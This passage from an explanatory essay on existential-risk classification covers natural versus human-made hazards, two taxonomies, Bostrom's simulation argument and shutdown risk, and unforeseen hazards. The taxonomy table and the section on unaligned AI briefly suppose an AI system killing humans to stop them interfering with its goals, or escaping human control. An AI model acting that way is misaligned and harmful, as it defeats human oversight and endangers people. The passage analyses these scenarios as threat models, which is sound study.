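Baum quotes an annual probability of 0.006% for eruptions that throw out at least a trillion tons of material, or about 0.6% per century. If one in a hundred such eruptions would cause the permanent collapse of today's civilisation, the risk for the century would be 0.006%. If one in ten would do so, it would be 0.06%. Geologists can improve the estimate of how often eruptions happen by studying old deposits, but those deposits provide almost no evidence about how modern trade would cope with several failed harvests. Baum thinks that most natural hazards have stayed roughly constant over human history, while human society has changed enormously. Evidence from the distant past can therefore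 help estimate how often a hazard occurs, even if it is nearly useless for estimating the chance that the hazard would cause collapse today.

This separation helps much less with an engineered virus. The trigger is something people might choose to do with recently developed tools, and there is no long record from which to estimate how often they will do it.

Origin also matters for prevention. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg argue in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) that natural and engineered pandemics might call for different policies even if they spread in the same way and damaged the same systems. For example, restricting access to dangerous information could stop a terrorist from engineering a virus, but it wouldn't stop a natural virus from passing from bats to people. People can also be held responsible for what they cause, which gives them a reason to be careful,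 though Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that fear of blame also leads people to hide dangers.

Avin and colleagues describe threats in a way that keeps what is useful in the distinction and accommodates much of Baum's criticism. Some threats, such as the impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid, have existed since our species emerged. Others, including natural pandemics and the collapse of ecosystems, have become more likely as the population and its demand for resources have grown. New technologies have added threats that did not exist before. The airborne virus from the farm belongs to the second group, as an old danger that people have made worse, so nobody has to decide whether it is really natural.

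### Sorting by mechanism

Other classifications follow how a disaster unfolds, whether its origin is natural or human. Avin and colleagues divide every scenario into three parts. First, a threat disrupts a critical system, one whose failure could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These systems range from the physical conditions for life, through cells and organs, to ecosystems and technological systems such as food supply and health care. Second, the damage spreads worldwide, which might happen through a global natural process, through human networks such as air travel and the internet, or through something that copies itself, such as a virus or a computer worm. Third, people fail to prevent or contain it because of individual misjudgement, badly designed institutions or a lack of international cooperation.

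Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider only extinction. They follow a risk through three stages, and humanity has a defence at each. The chance of extinction is the product of the chances that the risk gets past each defence.

Their origin stage subdivides human-made risks by how many people it takes to cause the harm and whether those people foresee or intend it. When a small group causes the harm, the risk is *unseen* if they don't foresee it, an *accident* if they foresee it but don't intend it, and *malicious* if they intend it. The corresponding terms for large groups are *latent*, *commons* and *conflict*. Asbestos never threatened the species, but it was a latent risk because people used it widely before they knew it caused disease. The boundary between small and large groups is somewhere between a hundred thousand and a million people, but most plausible risks are well to one side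 of it.

The scaling stage concerns how the damage becomes global. A *large* risk is global before anyone can respond. A *leverage* risk grows enormously in a few steps, as when a handful of people can launch a nuclear arsenal. A *cascading* risk grows through many smaller steps, as an epidemic does.

The last stage, called the endgame, concerns how the catastrophe kills the survivors. It might be present everywhere people could live (*ubiquity*), travel with people (*vector*), or involve someone or something that deliberately hunts them down (*agency*). It might also kill the species indirectly, by making the environment unable to support us (*habitat*) or by removing an ability we need in the long run (*capability*).

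The table applies both schemes to the same three scenarios. The classifications in the Cotton-Barratt column come from the paper itself. In the Avin column, the asteroid entry follows the paper's worked example, and the nuclear and AI entries extend its terms to those cases.

| Scenario | Avin and colleagues: system, spread, failure | Cotton-Barratt and colleagues: origin, scaling, endgame |
|---|---|---|
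| An asteroid strike causes an impact winter | Food supply, through lost sunlight; dust in the atmosphere; no means of deflection | Natural, large, habitat |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, and a nuclear winter follows | Food supply, through lost sunlight; smoke in the atmosphere; faulty warning system and a decision to launch | Accident, leverage, habitat |
| An AI system learns unexpectedly fast and kills humans to stop them interfering with its goals | Power, health and security systems; digital networks; developers fail to anticipate or contain it | Unseen, leverage, agency |

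In the Avin column, the asteroid and the nuclear war look almost the same up to the point where prevention fails. Both block sunlight and threaten mass starvation, as would a volcanic super-eruption. Avin and colleagues therefore suggest considering all three together and taking seriously methods of producing food without sunlight. These methods might seem too expensive as protection against asteroids alone, but could be worth having against all three.

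The other scheme shows more clearly how the asteroid strike and the accidental war differ, since telescopes help prevent the strike and more reliable warning systems help prevent the war. After a large asteroid hits, there is almost no time to stop the damage from becoming global, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend money on deflection beforehand and on resilience afterwards. Food reserves would help much less in the AI scenario than in the other two, because an intelligent opponent could anticipate the survivors' plans and act against them.

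Their nuclear examples suggest splitting an estimate for nuclear war according to how the war starts and what happens to the survivors. Besides the false alarm, they describe a conventional proxy war that escalates to nuclear weapons. Better radar would do little to prevent such a war. It destroys civilisation beyond recovery, and the survivors are later killed by a catastrophe that an advanced society could easily have avoided. They classify this scenario as conflict, leverage and capability.

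The categories also depend on what people know at the time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called the AI scenario unseen because nobody in 2020 knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave in this way, but they cited published warnings about it. A developer who read those warnings and built the system anyway would have foreseen the harm, so the same event would be an accident. Similarly, climate change was a latent risk while people burned fossil fuels without knowing the effects, and it became at least partly a commons risk once they knew but could not agree to stop.

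Avin and colleagues hope their scheme can also help researchers find unforeseen dangers by examining combinations of system and spread that no known scenario covers. They admit that even an exhaustive search could miss some. Their third dimension is much harder to set out in a table than the other two, because one entry such as "natural pandemic" splits into many cases once every possible human failure is included. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use fewer, broader categories and regard the two schemes as complementary.

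### The same choices within artificial intelligence

Classifying the risks from a single technology raises the same problems. Ord's one-in-ten estimate is for "unaligned" artificial intelligence, but MichaelA could not find a precise statement of what the term covers and listed five possibilities. A system might not be trying to do what its operators want. It might be trying, but make a catastrophic mistake. It might faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator. It might act on what humanity believes it values, when we would have wanted something else on reflection. Or a system with no goals of its own might cause harm as a side effect, for instance by destabilising nuclear deterrence.

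Several of these correspond to the origins Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish. The mistaken system is an accident if its developers foresaw the possibility, and the one that serves a malicious operator is a malicious risk. The system that carries out the wrong values is closer to Bostrom's flawed realizations, because deciding whether the outcome is a catastrophe requires a judgement about what is good.

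Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human control. A malicious operator or a system with goals of its own could bring about any of the three, so the endpoints do not correspond one to one with the categories in MichaelA's list.

Ord's total depends on how many of these five possibilities he meant to include. If one in ten covers all five, it is his whole estimate for artificial intelligence. If it covers only systems that pursue their own goals, and the other possibilities are not negligible, the full risk is higher than his table suggests. The nuclear case is the hardest to classify, because a nuclear war that an AI system helped to start could reasonably belong under either artificial intelligence or nuclear war, and Ord's estimate for the first is a hundred times his estimate for the second.

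## The simulation category

One existential risk is that we live in a simulation and its operators shut it down. The simulation argument is the main reason to take this hazard seriously, and it is also indirect evidence about all the other hazards. One way to avoid concluding that we are simulated is to suppose that civilisations like ours almost never survive long enough to build such simulations. Someone who is sure that our world is not a simulation can therefore ignore shutdown, but the argument affects their estimates for other hazards the most.

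### The argument step by step

Bostrom's argument in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) starts with substrate-independence, the premise that conscious experience does not require a biological brain and that a computer running a suitable program could have it too. Bostrom needs only a weak version, that copying the computational processes of a human brain in fine detail, for instance synapse by synapse, would be enough to produce conscious experience.

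The next premise concerns computing power. An ancestor simulation recreates the entire mental history of humankind. Bostrom estimates that one brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, so simulating 100 billion people living fifty years each would require roughly 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations. (His own total is about ten times lower, apparently a slip, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The operators could avoid computing every atom by leaving out the inside of the Earth, representing distant stars crudely, and filling in microscopic detail only when somebody looked through a microscope. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, enough to run a million such histories in about fifteen seconds even at the higher estimate.

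The rest is counting. Let f be the share of human-level civilisations that both reach technological maturity and run ancestor simulations, and let N be the average number that each of these runs. If real and simulated histories contain equally many people on average, the fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

F = fN / (fN + 1).

The 1 in the denominator stands for each civilisation's own unsimulated history. Suppose f is 0.0001 and N is 1,000,000. Then one civilisation in ten thousand runs simulations, and it runs a million of them. For every ten thousand real histories there are a million simulated ones, so F is 100/101, or about 99%.

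With N this large, F can be small only if f is extremely close to zero. To bring F below 1% in this example, f would have to be less than about one in a hundred million. It could be that small because civilisations fail to mature or because mature ones don't run simulations, so at least one of three propositions must be true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level reach maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilisations run ancestor simulations.
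3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from the third proposition to a belief about oneself. If a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, your credence that you are simulated should be x. He compares this to knowing that 60% of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no visible effects. If you have never had your DNA sequenced, you should be 60% confident that you carry it. The Doomsday argument needs a stronger premise, because its reference class includes future people whom you already know you are not.

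None of this shows that we live in a simulation. In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing one's credence roughly evenly among the three alternatives. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025), he gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but prefers not to name a figure. The philosopher Teruji Thomas goes further in *Simulation expectation*, arguing directly that a person with our evidence is much more likely to be simulated than not.

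### What it does to other estimates

The argument makes one combination of beliefs hard to hold, namely that ancestor simulations are plentiful across civilisations and that we are not in one. The credence left for this combination is

P(plentiful and we are unsimulated) = P(plentiful) × (1 − F).

Someone who has always assumed that our world is not a simulation might give a 20% chance that civilisations almost never mature, a 20% chance that mature ones almost never run simulations, and a 60% chance that simulations are plentiful, in which case F is 99%. The table shows, in rounded figures, two ways she could revise her beliefs after hearing the argument.

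| Possibility | Before the argument | If she accepts that she may be simulated | If she still rules that out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations almost never mature | 20% | 20% | 49% |
| Mature civilisations almost never run simulations | 20% | 20% | 49% |
| Simulations are plentiful and we are unsimulated | 60% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Simulations are plentiful and we are in one | 0% | 59.4% | 0% |

Both revisions remove almost all the probability from the future she had thought most likely. One moves it to the hypothesis that we are simulated and leaves her estimate that civilisations fail unchanged, while the other more than doubles that estimate. The argument alone does not determine which revision she should make, so she cannot derive a new probability of humanity's failure from it.

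The second alternative also affects what kind of success to expect. Bostrom concluded in 2002 that the argument makes it less likely that a posthuman world would contain many free individuals with large resources and human-like motives, since some of them would probably want to run ancestor simulations. Perhaps advanced societies ban such simulations everywhere because of the suffering they would cause, or perhaps posthumans lose interest because the simulations would teach them nothing and they can get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating their brains. A ban could be part of an excellent future. The loss of interest might also be part of a good future, or it might be a symptom of the erosion of values that Bostrom called a whimper.

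The simulation argument provides very little evidence about the danger of any one technology, such as engineered viruses. Someone who now gives 49% to its first alternative, that almost no civilisations at our level reach a posthuman stage, still does not know what stops them or when. Bostrom notes that a civilisation could stay near our present level for a long time before dying out, or could collapse and leave primitive societies behind indefinitely. He thinks the most natural interpretation is that some powerful technology, perhaps self-replicating nanotechnology, destroys its makers. But she would still have to study each technology directly to choose between the candidates.

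The first alternative requires a failure, or a set of failures, that almost no civilisation avoids. Asteroids seem unlikely to be the cause, since some civilisations would mature before a large one arrived. A weapon that nearly every civilisation discovers and almost none can control would fit better. If she has reason to think that engineered viruses are such a weapon, she should assign part of the increase to them. She should assign them much less if their danger depends on peculiarities of human biology or politics.

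It is easier to draw conclusions about the simulation argument's three alternatives from evidence about a particular hazard than the other way round, because the argument gives almost no detail about individual technologies. Bostrom points out that if we discovered a hazard on the way to maturity so hard to avoid that practically every civilisation succumbed to it, the first alternative would become more likely and the other two less so. If we approached maturity with no such danger in sight, the reverse would happen. A detailed study of one technology can therefore change how likely it is that we are simulated.

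Bostrom thinks that even if we are in a simulation, ordinary scientific study would remain the best guide to how the simulated world behaves, so geologists would have no reason to change their estimate of how often large volcanoes erupt. The main added risk would be that the simulation is shut down.

### Objections to the argument

Someone who rejects substrate-independence can accept that future computers will be enormously powerful but deny that simulated ancestors would have experiences. On this view, anyone who has experiences cannot be a simulated ancestor. If you are 50% confident that a computer could be conscious, you should be at most 50% confident that you are a conscious computer program. Bostrom assumes substrate-independence and says that its weak version is widely accepted. His annotated bibliography of the debate, *The Simulation Argument*, lists a paper in which the philosopher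 Barry Dainton argues that we may well be living simulated lives even if computers cannot be conscious.

Others doubt that the computation is possible. In a 2025 paper, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued from astrophysical constraints that it is nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. Bostrom replies that such critiques assume a simulation of everything, when the operators need only produce a convincing appearance for the people inside. Even if complete simulations were possible, he adds, the same computing power could run vastly more simplified ones, so we should expect to be in a simplified one.

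Philosophers have also criticised the indifference principle. According to Bostrom's bibliography, Brian Weatherson accepted every other step of the argument but examined four interpretations of the principle and found none that made the argument work. Bostrom answered that Weatherson had misread the principle. He also defends it with a bet in which, if 99% of people are simulated and everyone bets on being simulated, 99% of them win. Crawford objected that some theories of cosmology predict even more "freak observers", conscious brain states that form by chance from random fluctuations of matter. By the same reasoning, we would probably be freak observers ourselves, which Crawford took as a sign that the reasoning is faulty. Bostrom prefers to blame the cosmological theories.

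A different objection concerns the evidence for the whole argument. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, identifies three claims that cannot all be true:

- Science gives us good evidence about the physical limits of computation.
- Nothing we know favours our being physical humans over our being simulated, not even the apparent fact that we have two real hands.
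- We know at least as much about our own bodies as about the limits of computation.

Bostrom needs the first claim to argue that mature civilisations could run huge numbers of simulations. He needs the second because the indifference principle applies only if we have no evidence about which group we are in. He therefore has to reject the third, but it is hard to see why we should trust the physics of planet-sized computers while doubting that we have hands.

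Bostrom replies to objections of this kind that if we are in a simulation, the third alternative is true, and if we aren't, our evidence about computers is sound and the original argument succeeds. Birch had already considered a similar reply and thought it failed, because our being simulated would not show that most people are. The real laws of physics might be so restrictive that the operators need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate one person. That person might see what look like powerful computers, but the operators would only have to fake their appearance.

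Birch changes the DNA example to match. Suppose someone tells you that 60% of people carry the sequence, but only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. It is no longer clear that you should be at least 60% confident that you carry it.

Greene, another philosopher, replies to Birch that people in a simulation would still have real hands, though made of something unexpected. This answers Birch's example but not the underlying problem of what a simulated person could know about computers outside the simulation. Birch's objection also matters for the other hazards. If we have good evidence that we are physical humans, the woman in the table can keep her original figures, even if nearly everyone else with human-type experiences is simulated.

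*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) identifies a mathematical error in the original paper. The formula counts histories as if each contained the same number of people, but civilisations that eventually run simulations might have much smaller populations beforehand than those that never do. In the earlier example of ten thousand civilisations, the one that runs simulations has 100 billion people in its history, so a million simulations contain 10¹⁷ people. If each of the other civilisations has ten thousand times as many people, about 10¹⁹ people live unsimulated lives, and the true value of F is about 1%, rather than the 99% given by the formula.

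In one of the two repairs in "A Patch for the Simulation Argument", Bostrom and Kulczycki assume that civilisations that go on to run simulations and those that do not have pre-maturity populations that do not differ by an astronomically large factor, such as a million. If simulating civilisations have 100 billion people before maturity, the others would need an average of more than 100 million billion to exceed that factor. A steady population of 20 billion would take about 100 million years to reach that total, and Bostrom and Kulczycki expect a species like ours to die out or mature sooner. The repair works only if N, the average number of simulations, is much larger than a million, but their estimates of computing power allow for that.

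The other repair compares people at the same point in history. For example, each history that gets far enough has exactly one person whose birth is the billionth closest in time to the making of the first one-megahertz processor. A civilisation that lasts longer has no more such people, so its extra population no longer matters. An unpublished manuscript, *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, claims that both repaired versions contain serious errors, and that the corrected arguments are much less impressive.

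The astronomer David Kipping took a Bayesian approach in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020). He merges the first two alternatives into one hypothesis, that there are no ancestor simulations, and gives it the same prior probability as the hypothesis that there are some. With one real history and N simulated ones under the second hypothesis,

P(we are simulated) = ½ × 0 + ½ × N / (N + 1).

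Kipping calculates that the probability that we are simulated is below 50%, however many simulations are run. He adds that if humans began running such simulations themselves, this would rule out the hypothesis that no one runs them, and we would very probably be simulated.

The 50% limit comes from dividing the possibilities into two and giving each the same probability. Bostrom's even division into three gives about a third, and neither division rests on much evidence. Kipping and Bostrom agree on the main point, because Kipping's calculation leaves a credence of only ½ × 1 / (N + 1) that simulations exist and we are not in one.

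### Shutdown as a hazard

Bostrom ranked shutdown third among the bangs in 2002. He admitted that it might seem frivolous next to a nuclear holocaust, but thought it would be dishonest to leave it out until someone refuted the simulation argument. Its probability is a product of two factors:

P(shutdown) = P(we are simulated) × P(shutdown if we are simulated).

If the probability that we live in a simulation is one third, and the probability that such a simulation would be shut down in the coming century is one in a thousand, the risk is one in three thousand. The objections above all concern the first probability. The second depends on the motives and budget of operators about whom we know almost nothing, so a precise figure for the risk of shutdown would be misleading.

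The operators might end the simulation for reasons unrelated to us, such as running out of money or finishing the experiment. Our own development could also lead them to end it, because a posthuman civilisation would use far more computing power than we do. Bostrom wrote that simulating even one might be prohibitively expensive, in which case we should expect the simulation to end when we were about to become posthuman. Being simulated would ordinarily be good news, since it makes the first alternative less likely. But if operators routinely stop simulations just before the posthuman stage, our best hope is the second alternative.

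The simulators might have gentler options than shutting the simulation down, such as limiting how much computing power we use. Bostrom also notes that ending a simulation would not necessarily mean ending the individuals in it. It is unclear whether a shutdown would be as bad as the extinction of an unsimulated humanity, since conscious life would go on outside the simulation. However, many cosmologists think the universe is infinite and contains other beings just like us, so conscious life could also go on elsewhere after any human extinction.

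In a paper summarised in Bostrom's bibliography, Jenkins predicts that the technology for such simulations will become widely available around 2050, and argues that our own simulation will probably end then, making planning beyond that date futile. The argument depends on that forecast and on the assumption that operators would want to prevent simulations within simulations. Someone would need to be nearly certain of both to justify giving up on long-term plans.

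It is even harder to judge whether ordinary good or bad conduct could change the operators' minds. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people who might be simulated should try to be more entertaining and praiseworthy. Bostrom thinks such considerations are weak and that others partly cancel them, and he recommends that we behave in much the same way whether or not we are simulated.

Humanity's long survival does not put a useful upper limit on the rate of shutdown. Nobody survives a shutdown to report it, and our memories and records of earlier times might have been written into the program. If the trigger is a particular level of technology, two hundred thousand years of survival below that level is no evidence of what will happen when we reach it. The operators' time may also run very differently from ours. If a whole human history takes one second to compute, a power failure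 once a year would interrupt about one history in thirty million.

Survival can still be evidence about whether we are simulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki imagine that we have reason to believe every civilisation that runs ancestor simulations does so within a year of making its first one-megahertz processor. They also imagine reason to believe that these civilisations end any simulation whose inhabitants cannot run ancestor simulations within a few years of making such a processor themselves. Under those assumptions, we would probably not be in a simulation, because we made such a processor decades ago and still cannot run ancestor simulations. But we have no reason to believe anything so specific about the operators.

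### Greene's warning about simulation research

According to *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (Greene, 2018), running ancestor simulations might increase the danger, and so might experiments to find out whether we live in one.

He illustrates the first with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that can run millions of variations of her past life. To prevent simulations within simulations, the program terminates any simulated Margaret who decides to run it. Margaret wants to see the results but doesn't know whether she is the original. Greene assigns a value of 1 to running the program if she is the original, −1 to running it if she is simulated, and 0 to not running it.

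Margaret's choice is evidence about her situation, because the simulated Margarets reason much as the original does. If she runs the program, the original probably ran it too, so there are millions of simulated Margarets and she is probably one of them. In evidential decision theory, the value of an act depends on what one should expect given that one performs it. The value of running the program is therefore P(original if she runs it) − P(simulated if she runs it), which is close to −1, so she should refrain.

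Causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it would cause, may give no stable answer to someone deciding whether to run the simulation program, because running it looks more dangerous as she becomes more confident that she will, and safer as she becomes less confident. Greene thinks running it is irrational on any intuitive view. If she expects to refrain for reasons the original would share, she can conclude that nobody ever ran the program and that she is the original.

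In our own case, we don't know that operators would end a simulation whose inhabitants built simulations of their own. Greene replies that physicists would not have accepted even a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, would destroy the world unless the rewards were extreme. He adds that ancestor simulations are worse than other demanding uses of computers, such as proving theorems, which needs a limited amount of computation, because simulations that contain further simulations could need an unlimited amount.

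If other civilisations reason in the same way, few of them will run ancestor simulations. Harris uses this in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* to argue that the second alternative is true. Bostrom replies in his bibliography that the agreement among civilisations would have to be extremely strong. The worked example supports him, since F is still 99% when only one civilisation in ten thousand runs simulations. Greene's argument is therefore more persuasive as advice to a civilisation like ours than as a prediction of what almost every other civilisation will do.

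Greene's other warning is about experiments. The physicists Beane, Davoudi and Savage proposed looking for signs that the universe runs on a grid of discrete points, which might show up in the directions of high-energy cosmic rays. Greene compares such a test to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. A negative result would prove very little, because the simulation's operators could program any observation we might make, and a positive result might lead them to end the simulation. For example, if they were studying the causes of the First World War, a history whose people had discovered that they were simulated might no longer be useful to them.

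Philosophical argument is safer than experiment because people in an unsimulated civilisation would make the same arguments. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) adds that a simulation's operators have probably wondered whether they are simulated, and could hardly panic each time a simulated civilisation wondered this too.

Even a successful experiment might disturb history less than Greene fears. Wars, careers and epidemics would continue, and many people already believe that someone created the world. A faulty experiment could also convince an unsimulated civilisation that it was simulated, so the operators might want to see how people react to that belief. If the operators suspected that they were in a simulation too, they would have even more reason to keep watching.

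Bostrom agrees with Greene that we should probably not run a test that could settle whether we live in a simulation. But he doubts we could design one, since the operators could falsify the results or edit our memories. He also thinks they would have little reason to use anything as wasteful as a uniform grid covering the whole observable universe. If so, the cosmic-ray search is unlikely to endanger anyone, because even in a simulation it would probably find nothing.

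## The catch-all category: risks nobody has foreseen

The probability of a danger that nobody has thought of is even harder to estimate than that of simulation shutdown, because there is no known mechanism to study. We can estimate it only from indirect evidence, such as how often people have discovered new dangers in the past.

Bostrom thought it foolish to be confident that people had already imagined every significant risk, so he included "something unforeseen" in all four of his outcome classes. He needed more than one entry because an unknown hazard might kill everyone, stop a ruined civilisation from recovering, or spoil a posthuman future. Among the bangs, he ranked the unforeseen seventh of eleven, just below an accident with self-replicating machines and above asteroid impacts.

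His next entry, physics disasters, is partly a catch-all too. His main worry was that physicists, who keep discovering strange phenomena, might find a more realistic danger than the disasters he named.

Leaving the catch-all out of a calculation amounts to giving it a probability of zero. If three known hazards have probabilities of 10%, 5% and 1%, the chance of success is 84% only if nothing else can go wrong. If unforeseen hazards add another 3%, the chance falls to 81%.

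### Why "something else" predicts nothing

*G.A. Barnard* (Mayo 2014) transcribes a discussion, published in 1962, in which statisticians faced this problem. George Barnard objected that the probabilities of hypotheses add up to one only if the list of them is complete, and that nobody can list every hypothesis. Leonard Savage answered that one can complete the list by adding "something else", if one can honestly regard it as improbable. Barnard then asked how likely a penny is to come up heads if "something else" is true. Nobody knows, because that hypothesis doesn't describe how the penny behaves. Dennis Lindley proposed giving the unlisted hypotheses a probability ε, the letter mathematicians use for very small quantities, and stating every other result on the condition that they are false. Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1, and that the choice of letter had "an emotional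 significance".

Egon Pearson remarked that people know at the start that their probabilities are conditional but forget it when they reach the answer. The same can happen with a total for existential risk, which is conditional on the list of hazards being complete unless it includes a catch-all category.

The philosopher Abner Shimony later called the extra hypothesis the "catchall". Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, explains why it causes trouble for Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

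P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of finding evidence E if hypothesis H is true. Salmon called this likelihood "utterly intractable" when H is the catch-all, because working it out would mean predicting the future course of science.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a hazard nobody has described will cause a catastrophe this century, and then considers that no such catastrophe has happened since 1945. If the hazard has been present all along, and is dangerous enough that eighty years without a catastrophe were only 50% likely, her estimate should fall to about 5%. If it depends on an invention that nobody has made yet, it couldn't have caused a catastrophe in those years, so her estimate should stay at 10%. She can't tell which figure is right without knowing something about the hazard.

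Salmon avoided the problem by comparing named theories only with each other. Dividing the formula for one theory by the formula for another gives

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = P(T₁) P(E | T₁) / (P(T₂) P(E | T₂)),

and P(E), the only term that involved the catch-all, cancels out. This is enough to rank asteroids against engineered viruses, but it can't produce a total, because a total has to include whatever the catch-all contributes. It can also leave the truth out altogether. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, uses the nineteenth-century dispute over whether light consists of particles or waves. Physicists could compare the two theories, but as they then stood both faced insuperable difficulties, and the better answer was one that nobody had yet thought of.

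The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists normally overlook serious possibilities in fundamental science. As *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* summarises his claim, there are very likely alternatives that nobody has conceived and that are at least as plausible, on present evidence, as our best theories. According to *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”* (2025), he infers this by induction from the whole history of science. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes John Stuart Mill's earlier view that, besides the hypotheses we compare, there are "probably a thousand more which are equally possible" but which our minds are unfitted to conceive.

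Stanford's argument casts doubt on any conclusion reached by ruling out alternatives one by one. Someone reasons this way if they study asteroids, viruses and nuclear war in turn, find each unlikely to end humanity, and conclude that humanity is safe. However, Stanford is concerned with fundamental theories, and many hazards can be identified without a new one. For example, working out that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight required a calculation but no new physics. Unforeseen hazards may therefore be easier to find than unconceived theories.

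Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, give an example of how much an unlisted hypothesis can matter. A food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five tests come back positive, so on those assumptions the kitchen is almost certainly careless. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would have made five positives certain. Even if she had initially given contamination a 0.1% chance and split the rest equally between the other two hypotheses, it would now be about 86% likely.

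When a new hypothesis appears, Wenmackers and Romeijn split the catch-all into that hypothesis and a new catch-all, and leave the ratios among the old hypotheses unchanged. They represent the catch-all's probability by a set of possible values, and note that Shimony had suggested not giving it a probability. If the catch-all has a fixed probability, each new theory has to take its share from what is left of it. The philosopher John Earman was dissatisfied with this because later theories would get smaller and smaller shares.

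Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks has the same problem. If someone transfers 0.3 percentage points from it to each newly discovered hazard, eleven discoveries will use it up. But each discovery is also evidence that people had been overlooking hazards, which is a reason to think more remain.

### Counting discoveries since 1945

One way to estimate the risk in the catch-all category is to count how often people have recognised a serious new hazard. The table is one possible list of hazards that scientists have described since the first atomic bombs and that some have taken seriously as threats to civilisation or the species.

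| Date | Hazard | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Machines that make themselves ever more intelligent | An essay by I. J. Good, who had also taken part in the statisticians' discussion |
| 1980 | Asteroid impacts as a cause of mass extinction | A layer of rock in Italy with an unusual amount of iridium |
| 1980–82 | Vacuum decay, an expanding bubble of altered space that destroys all matter | Theoretical physics |
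| 1982–83 | Nuclear winter | Calculations of the smoke from burning cities |
| 1984 | Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter into more of itself | Theoretical physics |
| Mid-1980s | Self-replicating nanotechnology | Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* |
| 2001 | Engineered viruses that overcome vaccines | An experiment with mousepox that went wrong |
| 2024 | Mirror life | A review by biologists, immunologists and ecologists |

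In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that fires after a nuclear war could fill the air with enough smoke to darken the sky. The following year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues estimated how far temperatures would drop and called the result nuclear winter. By then the superpowers had had large arsenals for more than twenty years. The hazard therefore already existed during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but nobody deciding what to do could take it into account.

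Scientists warned about mirror life before anyone could create it. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* ("Confronting Risks of Mirror Life") that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, and that it might spread through ecosystems with few natural enemies. Some of them had previously hoped to create mirror cells. The group thought this was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it to be safe.

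Researchers debated the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. That year in *Nature*, Ting Zhu, a biochemist who works on mirror-image molecules, argued that living mirror cells were a long way off and that fear of them should not stop research on the molecules, which might be useful in medicine. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* discussed mirror life when it moved its Doomsday Clock closer to midnight, and complained that there was still no international plan for dealing with it. The dispute is mostly about which research to restrict and how soon.

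Eight discoveries in about eighty years suggest ten per century. Chance alone makes this figure uncertain, because eight events are compatible with a true rate of anything from about four to about twenty per century. To turn the rate into a risk, one has to multiply it by the average chance that a newly discovered hazard causes an existential catastrophe:

risk from unforeseen hazards ≈ number of new hazards × average chance of catastrophe from each.

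If the next century brings ten unforeseen hazards, and each is as dangerous as Ord thinks nuclear war is (1 in 1,000), together they add about 1%. To reach his figure of 1 in 30, the average would have to be about 1 in 300. If just one of the ten were as dangerous as he thinks unaligned artificial intelligence is, it would add 10% by itself. The total therefore depends mostly on how dangerous the worst hazard is, which can't be inferred from the number of hazards.

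The count is also a matter of judgement. Most physicists now regard vacuum decay and strange matter as no threat in practice, so perhaps they should not be on the list. The list also mixes hazards that already existed, such as asteroids, which were just as dangerous before 1980, with hazards that do not exist yet, such as mirror bacteria. Dates are uncertain too, since a 2010 article in *Wired* had already raised the danger of mirror cells. More people now look for such hazards, which could raise the rate of discovery without any increase in danger. A hazard that killed everyone before anyone described it would have left nobody to make the list. Bostrom compares each invention to a draw from an urn that may contain a disastrous one, and if people start drawing faster, the past rate may not continue.

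### Expert judgement and systematic search

Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 makes up about a fifth of his total for all existential risks in the next hundred years. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA was surprised that it was about 33 times as high as Ord's estimates for either nuclear war or climate change, but was not inclined to raise or lower it. In the comments, MichaelA warned that later estimates might agree with Ord's only because the people making them had already read his.

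A careful list of human-made dangers drawn up in 1945 would probably have included nuclear war but not artificial intelligence or genetically engineered viruses. Those two sources account for about 70% of the sum of Ord's estimates for human-made risks, which suggests that a large allowance for the unforeseen is reasonable. But this rough check depends on Ord's own estimates, and anyone who thinks he greatly overestimated the risk from artificial intelligence will conclude that the 1945 list missed much less.

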